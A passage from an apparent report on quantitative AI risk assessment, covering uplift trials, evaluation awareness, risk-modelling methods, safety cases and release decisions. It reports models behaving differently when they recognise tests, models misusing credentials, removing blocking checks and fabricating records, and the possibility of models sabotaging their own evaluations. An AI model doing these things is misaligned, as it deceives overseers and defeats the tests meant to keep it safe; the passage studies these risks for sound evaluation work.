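A developer can also pay for a study in more realistic conditions. One important question about biological weapons is whether a language model helps untrained people do practical laboratory work, and a developer cannot answer it with written test questions. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices carried out biology tasks in a laboratory, some with help from language models and the others with only the internet.

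Four of the roughly 77 novices with a language model (5.2 per cent) completed the main sequence of tasks, the trial's primary outcome, compared with five of the roughly 77 without one (6.6 per cent). A standard approximate calculation from these counts gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two success rates. The result is therefore compatible with the models having cut the novices' chance of success by four-fifths or nearly tripled it.

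The interval is this wide because the outcome was rare and the number of participants was modest. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 per cent, the trial would have needed about 640 participants, four times as many as it had. A developer can do this calculation before paying for a trial. If the developer cannot afford enough participants, it may do better to choose an outcome that more of them will reach.

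The researchers later took roughly this approach, combining the results of the individual tasks. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but the interval ranges from success being about a quarter less likely to its being more than two and a half times as likely. Because the researchers did this analysis after the trial, it is weaker evidence than the result for the outcome they had chosen in advance.

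The trial still showed that the models tested did not enable most novices to complete the work, since the upper end of the exact 95 per cent interval for the success rate of novices with a model is about 13 per cent. This is useful to a developer that feared such an effect, but a developer that wanted to rule out a doubling of the success rate would still need a safety margin.

The trial tested models from mid-2025. A larger trial of the same models would narrow the interval but would provide little evidence about more capable models released later, or about people with some training. A company that has adopted precautionary safeguards while it waits for such a study should therefore allow for the possibility that the study will be too imprecise or out of date to justify removing them.

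### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that evaluation awareness makes it harder to rely on the tests behind the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The usual worry is that a model will recognise a test and either behave better than it would in use or deliberately hide a dangerous ability, so that it looks safer than it is.

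In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested whether six models respected safety warnings that they met during long tasks, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

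Success seems to have depended most on what a model thought the test was for. Models succeeded in 46.1 per cent of attempts overall. The rate was 61.3 per cent when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent when they thought they had to resist malicious instructions planted in the task, presumably because they took the genuine warning for a trick.

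Some other difference between the attempts could explain these figures, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered the rate. This is good evidence that beliefs about the objective can change behaviour, although it does not prove they explain the whole gap.

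More runs would not have revealed the gap between the test and real use. With 10,000 independent attempts, sampling error on a score of 46.1 per cent would be about one percentage point either way, while the gap was at least ten points. A developer cannot correct for this by assuming that every model behaves somewhat worse in use than in tests, because a model can also behave better in use.

The study covers only one kind of behaviour, six models and one company's product. According to Infobae, the researchers warn that they matched tests to real situations only approximately. Better conduct around ordinary warnings is also weak evidence about rare and serious misconduct, such as sabotage. A company may have no real examples of such misconduct to compare with its tests, and waiting for some would defeat the purpose of testing.

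Counting how often a model mentions a test is an imperfect measure of awareness. In 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases in the OpenAI study, models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated. They wrote the same in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases, so they sometimes mistake real work for a test. They may also recognise a test without writing that they have. The forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes research on Mythos's internal workings that found the model doing this. The post adds that METR, in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, named evaluation awareness as its main concern with the alignment assessment.

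Evaluation awareness appears to be a growing problem. OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that evaluation awareness can make a test overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour in real use, and that a test realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even in a simulation based on real conversations, inconsistent answers from the simulated tools can reveal to a model that it is being tested.

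OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with AI agents that use large amounts of computing power to search for failures. Infobae reports that these agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user. Such searches can uncover failures that a fixed test misses, though they do not show how often the failures occur in ordinary use. Monitoring may also become harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI, 2 December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

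The invented company already plans to review records of its staff's work and can compare them with the test results. The comparison should reveal large differences in common behaviour before July, but not differences in rare misconduct.

### When to stop testing

Testing takes time and money, and there is always another test to run. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that sharply rising computing costs and the pace of AI development are putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate advanced models. A test is worth running only if its result could change the decision, so a programme should stop testing when no feasible result would change it, and cover the remaining uncertainty with margin.

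To apply the rule, the team lists the plausible results of the next test and the decision that would follow from each. It leaves out wildly unlikely results because they would change almost any decision.

Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards unless it can show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a model completes a certain network attack less than 5 per cent of the time. The model has succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 65 per cent for its true success rate. To avoid the safeguards, the company would need the model to fail the next 143 attempts in a row. Even if the true rate were only 7 per cent, the chance of that would be about 1 in 32,000. The interval is very wide, but every rate in it is above the 5 per cent threshold, so the company should stop testing and apply the safeguards.

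More trials are worthwhile when the true rate is close to the limit but not too close. Suppose the invented company will release its model only if it can show that the model complies with fewer than 1 per cent of dangerous requests. In the first 1,000 trials the model complies 10 times, so the true rate could be on either side of the limit. If the true rate is 0.8 per cent, about 5,400 trials would typically be enough to show that it is below 1 per cent. At £1 a trial, that costs far less than the £1 million the company loses for every week of delay. If the true rate is 0.99 per cent, however, the company would need more than 2.6 million trials, and would do better to spend the money on improving the filter.

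The team should decide in advance how many trials to run and when to examine the results. A model exactly at the limit has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a single check by luck. If the testers check after every batch and stop at the first favourable result, the model gets many chances to pass. Statisticians have methods for repeated checks, but the team has to adopt one before testing starts.

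A company may also stop testing because it has run out of money or time. The register should record this as a separate reason, because a further result might have changed the decision. The company then treats the missing result like any other late evidence, by assuming the worst or postponing the decision. It judges whether a delay would be worthwhile as part of the release decision. Where no test can supply a figure, the company may have to rely on expert elicitation, the structured collection of experts' probability estimates.

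Cheap test runs let the company reduce statistical uncertainty, which leaves more room under its risk limit for uncertainty it cannot reduce. Suppose the model complies twice in 1,000 trials, a rate of 0.2 per cent with an upper 95 per cent bound of 0.63 per cent. The company's experience with earlier models suggests that skilled users will achieve up to twice the rate its own testers found, so it doubles the bound to 1.26 per cent, and the model fails the 1 per cent limit. The company then runs 10,000 new trials and sees 20 compliances. The rate is still 0.2 per cent, but the bound falls to 0.29 per cent. Doubling this bound to make the same allowance for skilled users gives 0.58 per cent, and the model passes.

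The factor of two does not cover the possibility that a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested, and another 10,000 trials would not change this. The company still needs the monitoring and restrictions in its register to address that risk.

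## Estimating risk without merging the two kinds

Suppose the invented company will release its model only if it expects no more than 0.02 severe incidents a year, or one every fifty years. To check whether the model meets that limit, the company's analysts have to combine the test results with estimates of who will attack, how often and how successfully.

They conclude that the safeguards probably work as well as they did in the tests. In that case, to which they give a probability of 90 per cent, they expect 0.01 severe incidents a year. There is a 10 per cent chance that the testers missed a flaw, and then they expect 0.1 a year. The mean is

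0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.019

With an estimated rate of 0.019, the model narrowly meets the limit. But the true rate is either half the limit or five times the limit, and the single figure does not show the 10 per cent chance that it is five times.

### Six levels of treatment

In *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, Paté-Cornell (1996) distinguished six levels, numbered 0 to 5, at which an analyst can treat uncertainty. The last column shows how each applies to the invented company.

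| Level | What the analyst produces | The company's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A named hazard | Attackers may get past the safeguards |
| 1 | The worst case | Every attacker gets past them |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | 0.1 severe incidents a year |
| 3 | A best estimate | 0.01 a year |
| 4 | One risk curve, with a probability for every outcome | A curve that averages over both possibilities; mean 0.019 a year |
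| 5 | A family of risk curves | One curve with a probability of 90 per cent, another with 10 per cent |

Naming the hazard is enough if the company can remove it cheaply. A worst case has no probability, and somebody can usually imagine a worse one. Plausible upper bounds are more useful, but an analyst who makes a cautious assumption at every step cannot tell how cautious the final answer is. The best estimate has the opposite fault. Here it leaves out the flaw altogether because the flaw is less likely than not.

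At level 4 the analyst calculates the probability of each outcome with and without the flaw, weights the two sets by 90 and 10 per cent, and adds them. The resulting curve is a fair basis for a bet, but it does not show how useful further evidence would be, just as the single probability did not for the tested and untested coins.

A second company with decades of records might know that its rate is 0.019 a year. In any one year the two companies would face almost the same chance of an incident, 1.8 per cent for the first and 1.9 per cent for the second. The second would gain nothing from another search for flaws, but the first could learn a lot from one. If a search that catches four in five such flaws, without false alarms, found nothing, the first company's chance of having a flaw would fall from 10 to 2.2 per cent and its expected rate to 0.012 a year. Waiting would be much less informative,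 because a year of use without an incident would lower the chance of a flaw only to 9.2 per cent.

A level 5 analysis keeps the curves separate and gives each its own probability, so the company can see that most of its expected harm comes from something it could investigate. Kaplan and Garrick proposed such a family of curves in 1981. The extra level takes time and expert effort, and Paté-Cornell did not consider it worthwhile for every decision. For example, if even flawed safeguards kept the rate below 0.02, the upper bound at level 2 would be enough for the company to decide.

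### The two-loop simulation

An analyst can produce the family of curves by simulation, with one loop inside another. The outer loop draws what is fixed but unknown, and the inner loop draws chance events given that draw:

1. **Outer loop.** Draw whether the testers missed a flaw, with a probability of 0.1. Set the rate to 0.1 incidents a year if they did and 0.01 if they did not.
2. **Inner loop.** Keep that rate fixed and simulate ten years of use, drawing the number of incidents at random. Repeat this 10,000 times.
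3. Record the share of those simulated decades with at least one incident, at least two, and so on. These shares make one risk curve.
4. Go back to step 1 and draw again, 1,000 times in all.
5. Plot the curves together. If somebody needs a single curve, average them, but keep the family.

This example has only two possible rates, so about 900 of the 1,000 curves will be nearly identical and the other 100 or so will lie well above them. In a real analysis the outer loop would draw dozens of uncertain quantities and every curve would be different. The analyst might then show the middle curve and the two that enclose 90 per cent of the curves.

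With so simple a case, a formula can replace the inner loop. Incidents that occur independently at a constant average rate follow the Poisson distribution. If μ is the expected number in ten years, the chance of three or more is

P(3 or more) = 1 − e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2)

If the safeguards work, μ is 0.1 and the chance is about 0.015 per cent. If the testers missed a flaw, μ is 1 and the chance is 8 per cent. Weighting the two chances by 0.9 and 0.1 gives about 0.8 per cent. An analyst who treats the mean of 0.019 a year as the known rate would put μ at 0.19 and get 0.1 per cent.

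| Incidents in ten years | Safeguards work | Flaw missed | Weighted average | Mean treated as the known rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 15% | 17% |
| At least 2 | 0.5% | 26% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| At least 3 | 0.015% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The last two columns have the same expected number of incidents, 0.19, but the shortcut slightly overstates the chance of any incident and understates the chance of three or more by a factor of eight. A company that planned its emergency staff or insurance from the last column would be badly unprepared for several incidents.

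A programmer can make nearly the same mistake by putting a random draw in the wrong loop. If the program redraws whether there is a flaw in each simulated year, the chance of three or more incidents is calculated as about 0.15 per cent. This treats a missed flaw as if it came and went at random, when it would persist until somebody found it.

### Why shared ignorance does not average out

A missed flaw, like a mistake about how often a model complies with an untested request, affects every user at once. It also raises the rate in every year and at every company that relies on the same technology.

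Suppose 100 companies use identical safeguards, and each faces the rates in the example. Together they should expect 1.9 incidents a year, which is an average of about one a year if the safeguards work and about ten if they share a flaw. The chance of eight or more incidents in a year is 7.8 per cent.

Suppose instead that each company designs its own safeguards, with a separate 10 per cent chance of a flaw. About ten of the 100 will have flaws, and the total will still average 1.9 a year. The chance of eight or more falls to about 0.1 per cent, because it would take bad luck at many companies in the same year. A regulator that looked only at each company's mean would see no difference between the two industries.

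### SaferAI's method

There are few records of serious harm from AI, so analysts have to build figures like the company's rates of 0.01 and 0.1 from a *risk model*, which is a causal account, or scenario, of how a hazard leads to harm, with an estimate at each step. Touzet and colleagues at SaferAI argue that a risk model needs both scenarios and estimates, because estimates alone are incomplete and scenarios alone don't help in weighing costs against benefits.

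Their colleagues turned this into a procedure in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, begin by choosing scenarios, each a combination of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. They then calculate the harm in each scenario from four factors:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

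Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5 per cent succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raised each of these four numbers by only a fifth, the loss would roughly double, to $41 million.

The analysts first estimate each factor without AI, from past incidents and crime statistics. They then estimate it again for attackers who have an AI model of a given ability, which they measure by the hardest task the model can reliably complete in a standard set of tests. No data connect test scores to crime, so this step depends on expert elicitation. An expert might have to judge how likely a criminal group is to write working malware with a model that can solve a particular hacking puzzle but nothing harder.

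The elicitation follows a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons as a group, then answer again privately without having to agree. For each quantity they give the lowest plausible value, the highest, their best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies in the range. The bounds come first because people who start with a best guess tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

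A *Bayesian network* combines the answers. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain event or quantity and arrows show which nodes depend on which. One node is the test score, which influences the chance of success at each step of the attack. If an attacker must complete every step, the program multiplies the probabilities. If either of two routes is enough, with independent chances of success A and B, the probability of success is A + B − AB.

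The program then runs thousands of simulations. In each one, it picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's estimates, because an expert who thinks defenders are weak at one step probably thinks so at the others. Suppose an attack has five steps, and one expert gives each a 50 per cent chance of success while another gives each 90 per cent. The first expert's estimates imply that about 3 per cent of attacks succeed and the second's about 59 per cent, for an average of 31 per cent. If the program picked an expert afresh at every step, the average would be 17 per cent, and most simulations would give a figure between the two experts' totals, hiding most of their disagreement.

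Murray and colleagues use only one simulation loop, which covers missing knowledge alone, so it produces a range for the average annual loss, not for the loss in an actual year. For the invented company, this method would give the two rates and their probabilities but not the chance of three incidents in a decade. It avoids merging the two kinds of uncertainty by leaving one out. Murray and colleagues mention the two-loop simulation as a possible extension, which they omitted to keep the first version simple.

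The omission matters most for rare disasters. An average loss of $10 million a year could mean $10 million every year or $1 billion once a century, and a company would prepare differently for each. Murray and colleagues themselves expect the method to underestimate risk where a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and recommend modelling those events separately.

### What the cyber models found

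A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They range from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by the most capable states, and include ransomware attacks on small and large businesses. The paper divides each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 tactics, such as gaining access to a network and moving between its computers.

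In seven of the nine scenarios, the models estimated a higher expected loss when attackers had the best AI of October 2025 than when they had none. The largest proportional increase was for the amateurs' emails. The estimates were higher still for an imagined AI that could solve every task in the two sets of tests. AI sometimes brought in more attackers and sometimes made each attack more likely to work or more damaging, so no single factor explained the increases.

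In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large businesses, the estimated loss fell. The estimators' stated reason was that unreliable AI tools might slow down skilled attackers. Part of the fall, however, came from the way they gave their ranges, and it shows how an average can change while the best guess does not. For quantities such as damage, the method estimates the mean as

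mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

With an invented low estimate of 4, a best guess of 10 and a high estimate of 100, the mean loss is 24. If the next estimator keeps the best guess but lowers the high estimate to 28, the mean halves to 12. The estimators in these scenarios often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the analysts had used for the situation without AI, so the mean loss could fall even where AI had little effect on the most likely outcome.

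Human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small businesses. Nine of the 43 experts approached took part, and each had to supply 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, twice. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary security specialists, and one human expert reviewed its figures.

The researchers could compare the simulated and human experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times as large. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios and the human experts were nearer the truth, the published increases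 are much too low. Nobody knows whether either condition holds.

Murray and colleagues offer the exact figures mainly for comparing risks and locating disagreements, and advise against using them for decisions. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI, so a developer such as the invented company would have to add a factor for the chance that attackers get past its safeguards. The AI of October 2025 is also now well behind the best.

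### Bands instead of exact numbers

The nuclear industry calls this kind of analysis *probabilistic risk assessment*. Engineers work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, or forwards from a first failure to everything that might follow, and assign probabilities to the steps. In 2025, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three colleagues adapted it for AI in a form that requires less precision than SaferAI's method.

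Their basic formula has three factors:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

In the method Murray and colleagues describe, assessors assign likelihood to a broad band, and bands can differ by a factor of ten or more. They also assign severity to a band, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and use a matrix to combine the two into one of ten risk levels.

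The search for dangers is more systematic than SaferAI's. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), assessors go through a structured list of the system's abilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths from each ability to possible harms, and back from each harm to the abilities that would enable it. They also look for harms that could arise because the system is bad at something, which a study of criminals' use of capable AI would easily miss. Murray and colleagues object that this can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

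Bands make it harder to claim knowledge nobody has, but they are too coarse for a decision close to a limit. A band from 0.01 to 0.1 incidents a year includes the invented company's mean of 0.019, its limit of 0.02 and the rate with a missed flaw, so it cannot distinguish between them. Bands also widen quickly when uncertain factors are multiplied. If assessors can place each of three factors only within a tenfold range, the result could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. The width of a band does not show whether it comes from chance or from missing knowledge, so assessors have to record that separately.

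A company could reasonably use the two methods in sequence. It could use the structured list to find scenarios, use bands to discard the clearly minor ones, and seek detailed estimates only where they might change its decision.

### Whether the numbers are too precise

Critics of such estimates object that arithmetic on guesses makes the result look more accurate than the guesses justify. The invented company's result is open to this objection because it depends on a difference too small for any panel of experts to judge. The result meets the limit if the chance of a missed flaw is 10 per cent (an expected rate of 0.019) but fails if the chance is 12 per cent (a rate of 0.0208).

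Adding detail to a risk model can make the problem worse. Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop of 22 experts. Several of the organisers had built the methods under discussion. Participants doubted that complicated models are worthwhile with such poor data, because the results may depend heavily on badly founded assumptions. The number of possible links between factors also grows faster than the number of factors, from 10 pairs among five factors to 45 among ten. Most current models treat the factors as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

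Defenders of numerical estimates reply that verbal ones are no more accurate and are harder to correct. If analysts predict that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, almost any outcome will fit. If they predict a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, they know something in the model is wrong. One of SaferAI's models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can solve every task in one of the benchmarks the model uses. Murray and colleagues expect that security firms could detect such a rise. Two experts who disagree about the total can also use numbers to find out that they disagree only about, say, the number of attackers.

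Such checks are still rare. Murray and colleagues tried a small one, falsifying three of twelve probabilities before sending them to an expert reviewer. He objected to all three in the right direction, but he knew in advance that some might be false, and his objections were mild. He called one set of figures "probably a little high" after the researchers had raised its central value from 50 to 85 per cent. The test suggests that a reviewer will notice large errors, but it is weak evidence that the original values were right.

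Checking against real crime will also become harder, because as attackers adopt AI, there will be fewer attacks without it for comparison. Workshop participants thought controlled trials might become the only way to measure what AI adds.

A more practical reply is to use the estimates only to compare options. Two risk models may give very different annual losses but the same ranking of safeguards, which is enough to decide where to spend money. Participants were coming to think that the field should use several models together, as weather forecasters do, and treat disagreement between them as information. But a shared ranking does not help a company with a fixed limit, because it needs to know whether the rate is above or below 0.02.

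Keeping the two kinds of uncertainty apart also helps here. The statement "the expected rate is 0.019" is fragile, because a small change in one judgement reverses the decision. It is more robust to say that there is roughly a one in ten chance that the rate is five times the limit. That statement would hardly change if the experts moved from 10 to 12 per cent, and it shows the company what to worry about.

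### Errors that experts share

A panel of experts is no protection against a mistake that all of them make. If every expert's error has the same variance, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two, averaging *n* experts leaves this fraction of one expert's variance:

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

Averaging the estimates of nine experts with unrelated errors would cut the variance to a ninth of a single expert's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.56 of a single expert's, about what two independent experts would achieve, and no number of experts could bring it below 0.5. Experts who read the same reports, start from the same baseline figures and discuss their answers may well have correlated errors.

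Their ranges are not a reliable guide to these errors either. An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wider range. Among the nine human experts, the correlation between distance from the group and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some made this adjustment and others hardly did. Even an expert who made it perfectly would be overconfident if the whole group was wrong.

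All the experts in SaferAI's method also rely on the same test scores. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that if testers failed to bring out an AI model's full ability, or the model hid it, every estimate built on those scores will be too low. They expect this possibility would outweigh every other uncertainty if they added it to the network. The possibility resembles the invented company's missed flaw, and an analyst should put it in the outer loop, with one draw that affects every step of every scenario.

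Simulated experts may have even more in common. Five simulated experts from one language model share the same training data, and they agreed with one another more closely than the human experts did. Jackson and colleagues also raise circularity as a concern, since the model estimating the danger is the same kind of system as those being assessed. As AI systems become better at recognising evaluations, their estimates might also become biased in ways that are hard to detect.

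The case for using simulated experts is that human experts are scarce. Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, and one scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work. Some workshop participants distrusted simulated experts because so little evidence supports them, while others badly wanted them tested as a replacement for human experts. Participants also disagreed about whether good general forecasters could stand in for specialists on such technical questions. A company could use simulated experts for a first pass and reserve human experts for the factors that most affect its decision, provided it does not count five answers from one language model as five independent opinions.

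### Scenarios outside the model

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI counted 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method and modelled nine scenarios, favouring kinds of attack that had been common in the past. They accepted that this may leave out new kinds, such as an attack by an AI agent acting on its own, but expected these to be a small part of the risk over the following twelve months.

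Within eight months, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. None of the nine scenarios covers this, because all of them have human attackers. The incident weakens the argument for leaving such scenarios out, although one incident does not prove that they account for much of the total loss.

A scenario can also leave out attack routes. The standard remedy in a Bayesian network is a *leak* term, a small probability that the event happens in some way the model does not include. If an attacker can get into a computer network by two independent routes, with chances of 20 and 10 per cent, the chance that at least one works is 28 per cent. A 5 per cent leak raises it to about 32 per cent. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity. Any value would be a guess, but zero is almost certainly too low.

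For these reasons workshop participants thought that many present methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk. If the scenarios in the model already exceed the company's limit, that is enough to justify not releasing, because adding more scenarios will not bring the total down. Justifying a release also requires an allowance for everything outside the model. The invented company's scenarios add up to 0.019 severe incidents a year against a limit of 0.02, which leaves 0.001 a year, or one incident in a thousand years, for everything its analysts did not think of.

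## Deciding whether to release

The expected rate of 0.019 severe incidents a year is just below the invented company's limit of 0.02. The company's rule therefore allows it to release its model in July, despite the 10 per cent chance that a missed flaw puts the true rate at 0.1. Besides releasing the model to everyone or scrapping it, the company can delay the release to learn more, add safeguards or restrict access, depending on what it still doesn't know.

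### Matching the choice to the uncertainty

| Choice | When it fits | The invented company in July |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The risk meets the limit, with room for errors and unlisted dangers | Only 0.001 a year to spare |
| Delay to learn | Evidence could change the decision, and is worth the wait | Search the safeguards for a missed flaw |
| Add safeguards | Too much harm would occur even if everything worked as it did in the tests | Add a second filter |
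| Restrict access | Only real use can supply the evidence, or the harm grows with the number of users | Start with a few hundred vetted customers |
| Withhold | No other choice brings the risk below the limit, or nobody can bound a harm that would be irreversible | Keep the model back and work on its successor |

A company will often need two or three of these at once. Delay alone achieves little, since a company that waits six weeks without running a study will learn hardly anything.

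Restricting access reduces the risk even if the company learns nothing. Suppose vetting customers keeps out nine in ten attackers. The rate falls to 0.001 a year if the safeguards work and to 0.01 if the testers missed a flaw, so the mean falls from 0.019 to 0.0019. But the company loses most of its sales, and many honest people go without the model.

The choice also depends on whether the company can reverse it. A company that runs the model on its own computers can repair the safeguards or withdraw the model later. Once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone can keep a copy, so the company cannot use what it learns afterwards to protect the public from that model.

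### What a study is worth

A clean result from the search for a missed flaw, which catches four in five, would lower the chance of a flaw to about 2.2 per cent and the mean rate to about 0.012. To decide whether to pay for the search, the company needs to know what it would save. The chance that there is a flaw and the search finds it is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 per cent. Repairing the flaw would lower the rate from 0.1 to 0.01, preventing 0.09 incidents a year. If a severe incident costs £10 billion, the expected saving is

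0.08 × 0.09 × £10 billion = £72 million a year

The saving comes entirely from cases where the search finds something. A clean result prevents no incidents, but it increases the margin left under the limit for dangers outside the risk model from 0.001 to 0.008 a year.

If the search takes six weeks and each week of delay costs £1 million, as before, waiting for the result costs £6 million. The company could instead release the model in July, run the search at the same time and repair any flaw in September, which would give the same saving of £72 million a year from the seventh week onwards. Waiting therefore prevents only the harm that a findable flaw would do in the first six weeks, which is £72 million × 6/52, or about £8.3 million. That is only about £2.3 million more than the cost of waiting.

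The company pays the £6 million, while other people bear most of the £8.3 million. A company that counts only its own costs will therefore release first and search later. If it plans to publish the weights, it cannot make the repair afterwards, so the case for waiting is much stronger.

Each further search is worth less than the one before. After one clean result, a second search that catches four in five of the remaining flaws would save about £16 million a year, and after two clean results a third would save about £3 million. Even these savings depend on each search being able to find what the earlier ones missed, and a second team using the same methods would probably miss the same flaws.

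No search can bring the rate below 0.01, the rate when the safeguards work as intended, but better safeguards or restricted access can. A second filter that halved the rate, whether or not the existing safeguards had a flaw, would save £95 million a year, more than the search. The company could do both, although the search would then save only £36 million, because any flaw it found would do half as much harm.

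At £10 billion an incident, the limit of 0.02 allows £200 million of expected harm a year, so it makes sense only if the model's benefits are larger than that. A programme may also have to reduce a risk that already meets its limit. British safety regulation is based on the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that whoever is responsible for a risk may accept what remains when reducing it further would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. By that test, the invented company should add the second filter if it costs £20 million a year, even though the model meets the limit without it.

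### How a safety case works

The people who approve the release, and anyone who checks their decision, need to see how the evidence supports it. A safety case begins with the claim that the system is acceptably safe and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. It should also state what could make each claim false. Part of the invented company's case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
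|---|---|---|
| The risk model covers the most important attacks | Lists of scenarios from two separate teams | Neither team may have imagined the worst one |
| Testers brought out the model's dangerous abilities | Specialists' test results | Users may discover better techniques |
| The safeguards stop known attacks | Paid attackers' results | A missed flaw would affect every user |
| The model behaves in use as it did in tests | Records of the staff's work | The public will make different requests |
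| The company can withdraw the model in time | A rehearsal | Monitors may not notice a real attack |

Safety cases have a long history outside AI. Feakins and colleagues trace their formal introduction to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in *Goal Structuring Notation*, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

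A safety case doesn't replace a risk model. Touzet and colleagues point out that safety cases do not aim to cover every scenario or to estimate likelihood and severity, and they recommend using risk models as an input. The first claim in the table depends entirely on how good the risk model is.

Anthropic showed in 2024 how hard it would be to make a convincing case that a model is safe if it might sabotage its own tests. In one of its sketches of such a case, the developer monitors a model's internal workings for signs of deception or harmful plans. To test the monitor, the developer trains some models to misbehave and checks that the monitor detects it every time. But a model that became dangerous by accident might not resemble those trained to misbehave. Anthropic listed the weaknesses of each sketch and concluded that none fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

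### How confidence combines

If a conclusion needs every one of its supporting claims to be true, it is less certain than any of them. For ten independent claims, each held with 99 per cent confidence, the confidence that all are true is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

The company would need about 99.9 per cent confidence in each claim to be 99 per cent confident in the conclusion, and few claims about a new AI model warrant that much confidence.

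The assumption of independence matters little here. The joint confidence must lie between 90 per cent, if no two claims can fail together, and 99 per cent, if they always fail together.

Independence matters much more when a company offers two separate arguments and needs only one to be right. If two independent arguments each have a 90 per cent chance of being sound, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one is. But suppose both assume that the model did not recognise the tests, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it did. If each argument still has a 90 per cent chance overall, the chance that at least one is sound falls to about 95 per cent, and adding more arguments that share the assumption cannot raise it above 95 per cent.

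These figures are judgements, and multiplying them does not make them more accurate. They are useful for finding the weakest claim. If nine claims have 99.9 per cent confidence and one has 90 per cent, the joint figure is 89 per cent, and increasing confidence in the nine would hardly raise it.

A 10 per cent chance that some claim is false is also different from a 10 per cent chance of disaster. In the invented company's risk model, a missed flaw raises the rate from 0.01 to 0.1 incidents a year. A safety case should therefore explain what would happen if each claim were false, so that the company can use its spare safeguards to back up the claims whose failure would do the most harm.

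### Flaws in AI safety cases

A team arguing that its model is safe will tend to notice evidence that supports that conclusion. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" when a safety case has become a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision somebody has already made. Feakins and colleagues see a risk of this in current work on AI. They argue that AI researchers have adopted the name and prestige of safety cases from other industries without many of their methods.

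Their main objection is that AI researchers tend to write the case when the model is ready to release, so the argument is only that testers looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find it. Engineers judge whether an aeroplane is safe by the decisions that went into its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start the case before training, with decisions such as what data to leave out and whether to use a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

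They also find faults in the arguments themselves. One published template uses test evidence as direct support for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two. A model might have failed the tests because nobody brought out its full ability, and the developer would have to address that possibility in the missing argument.

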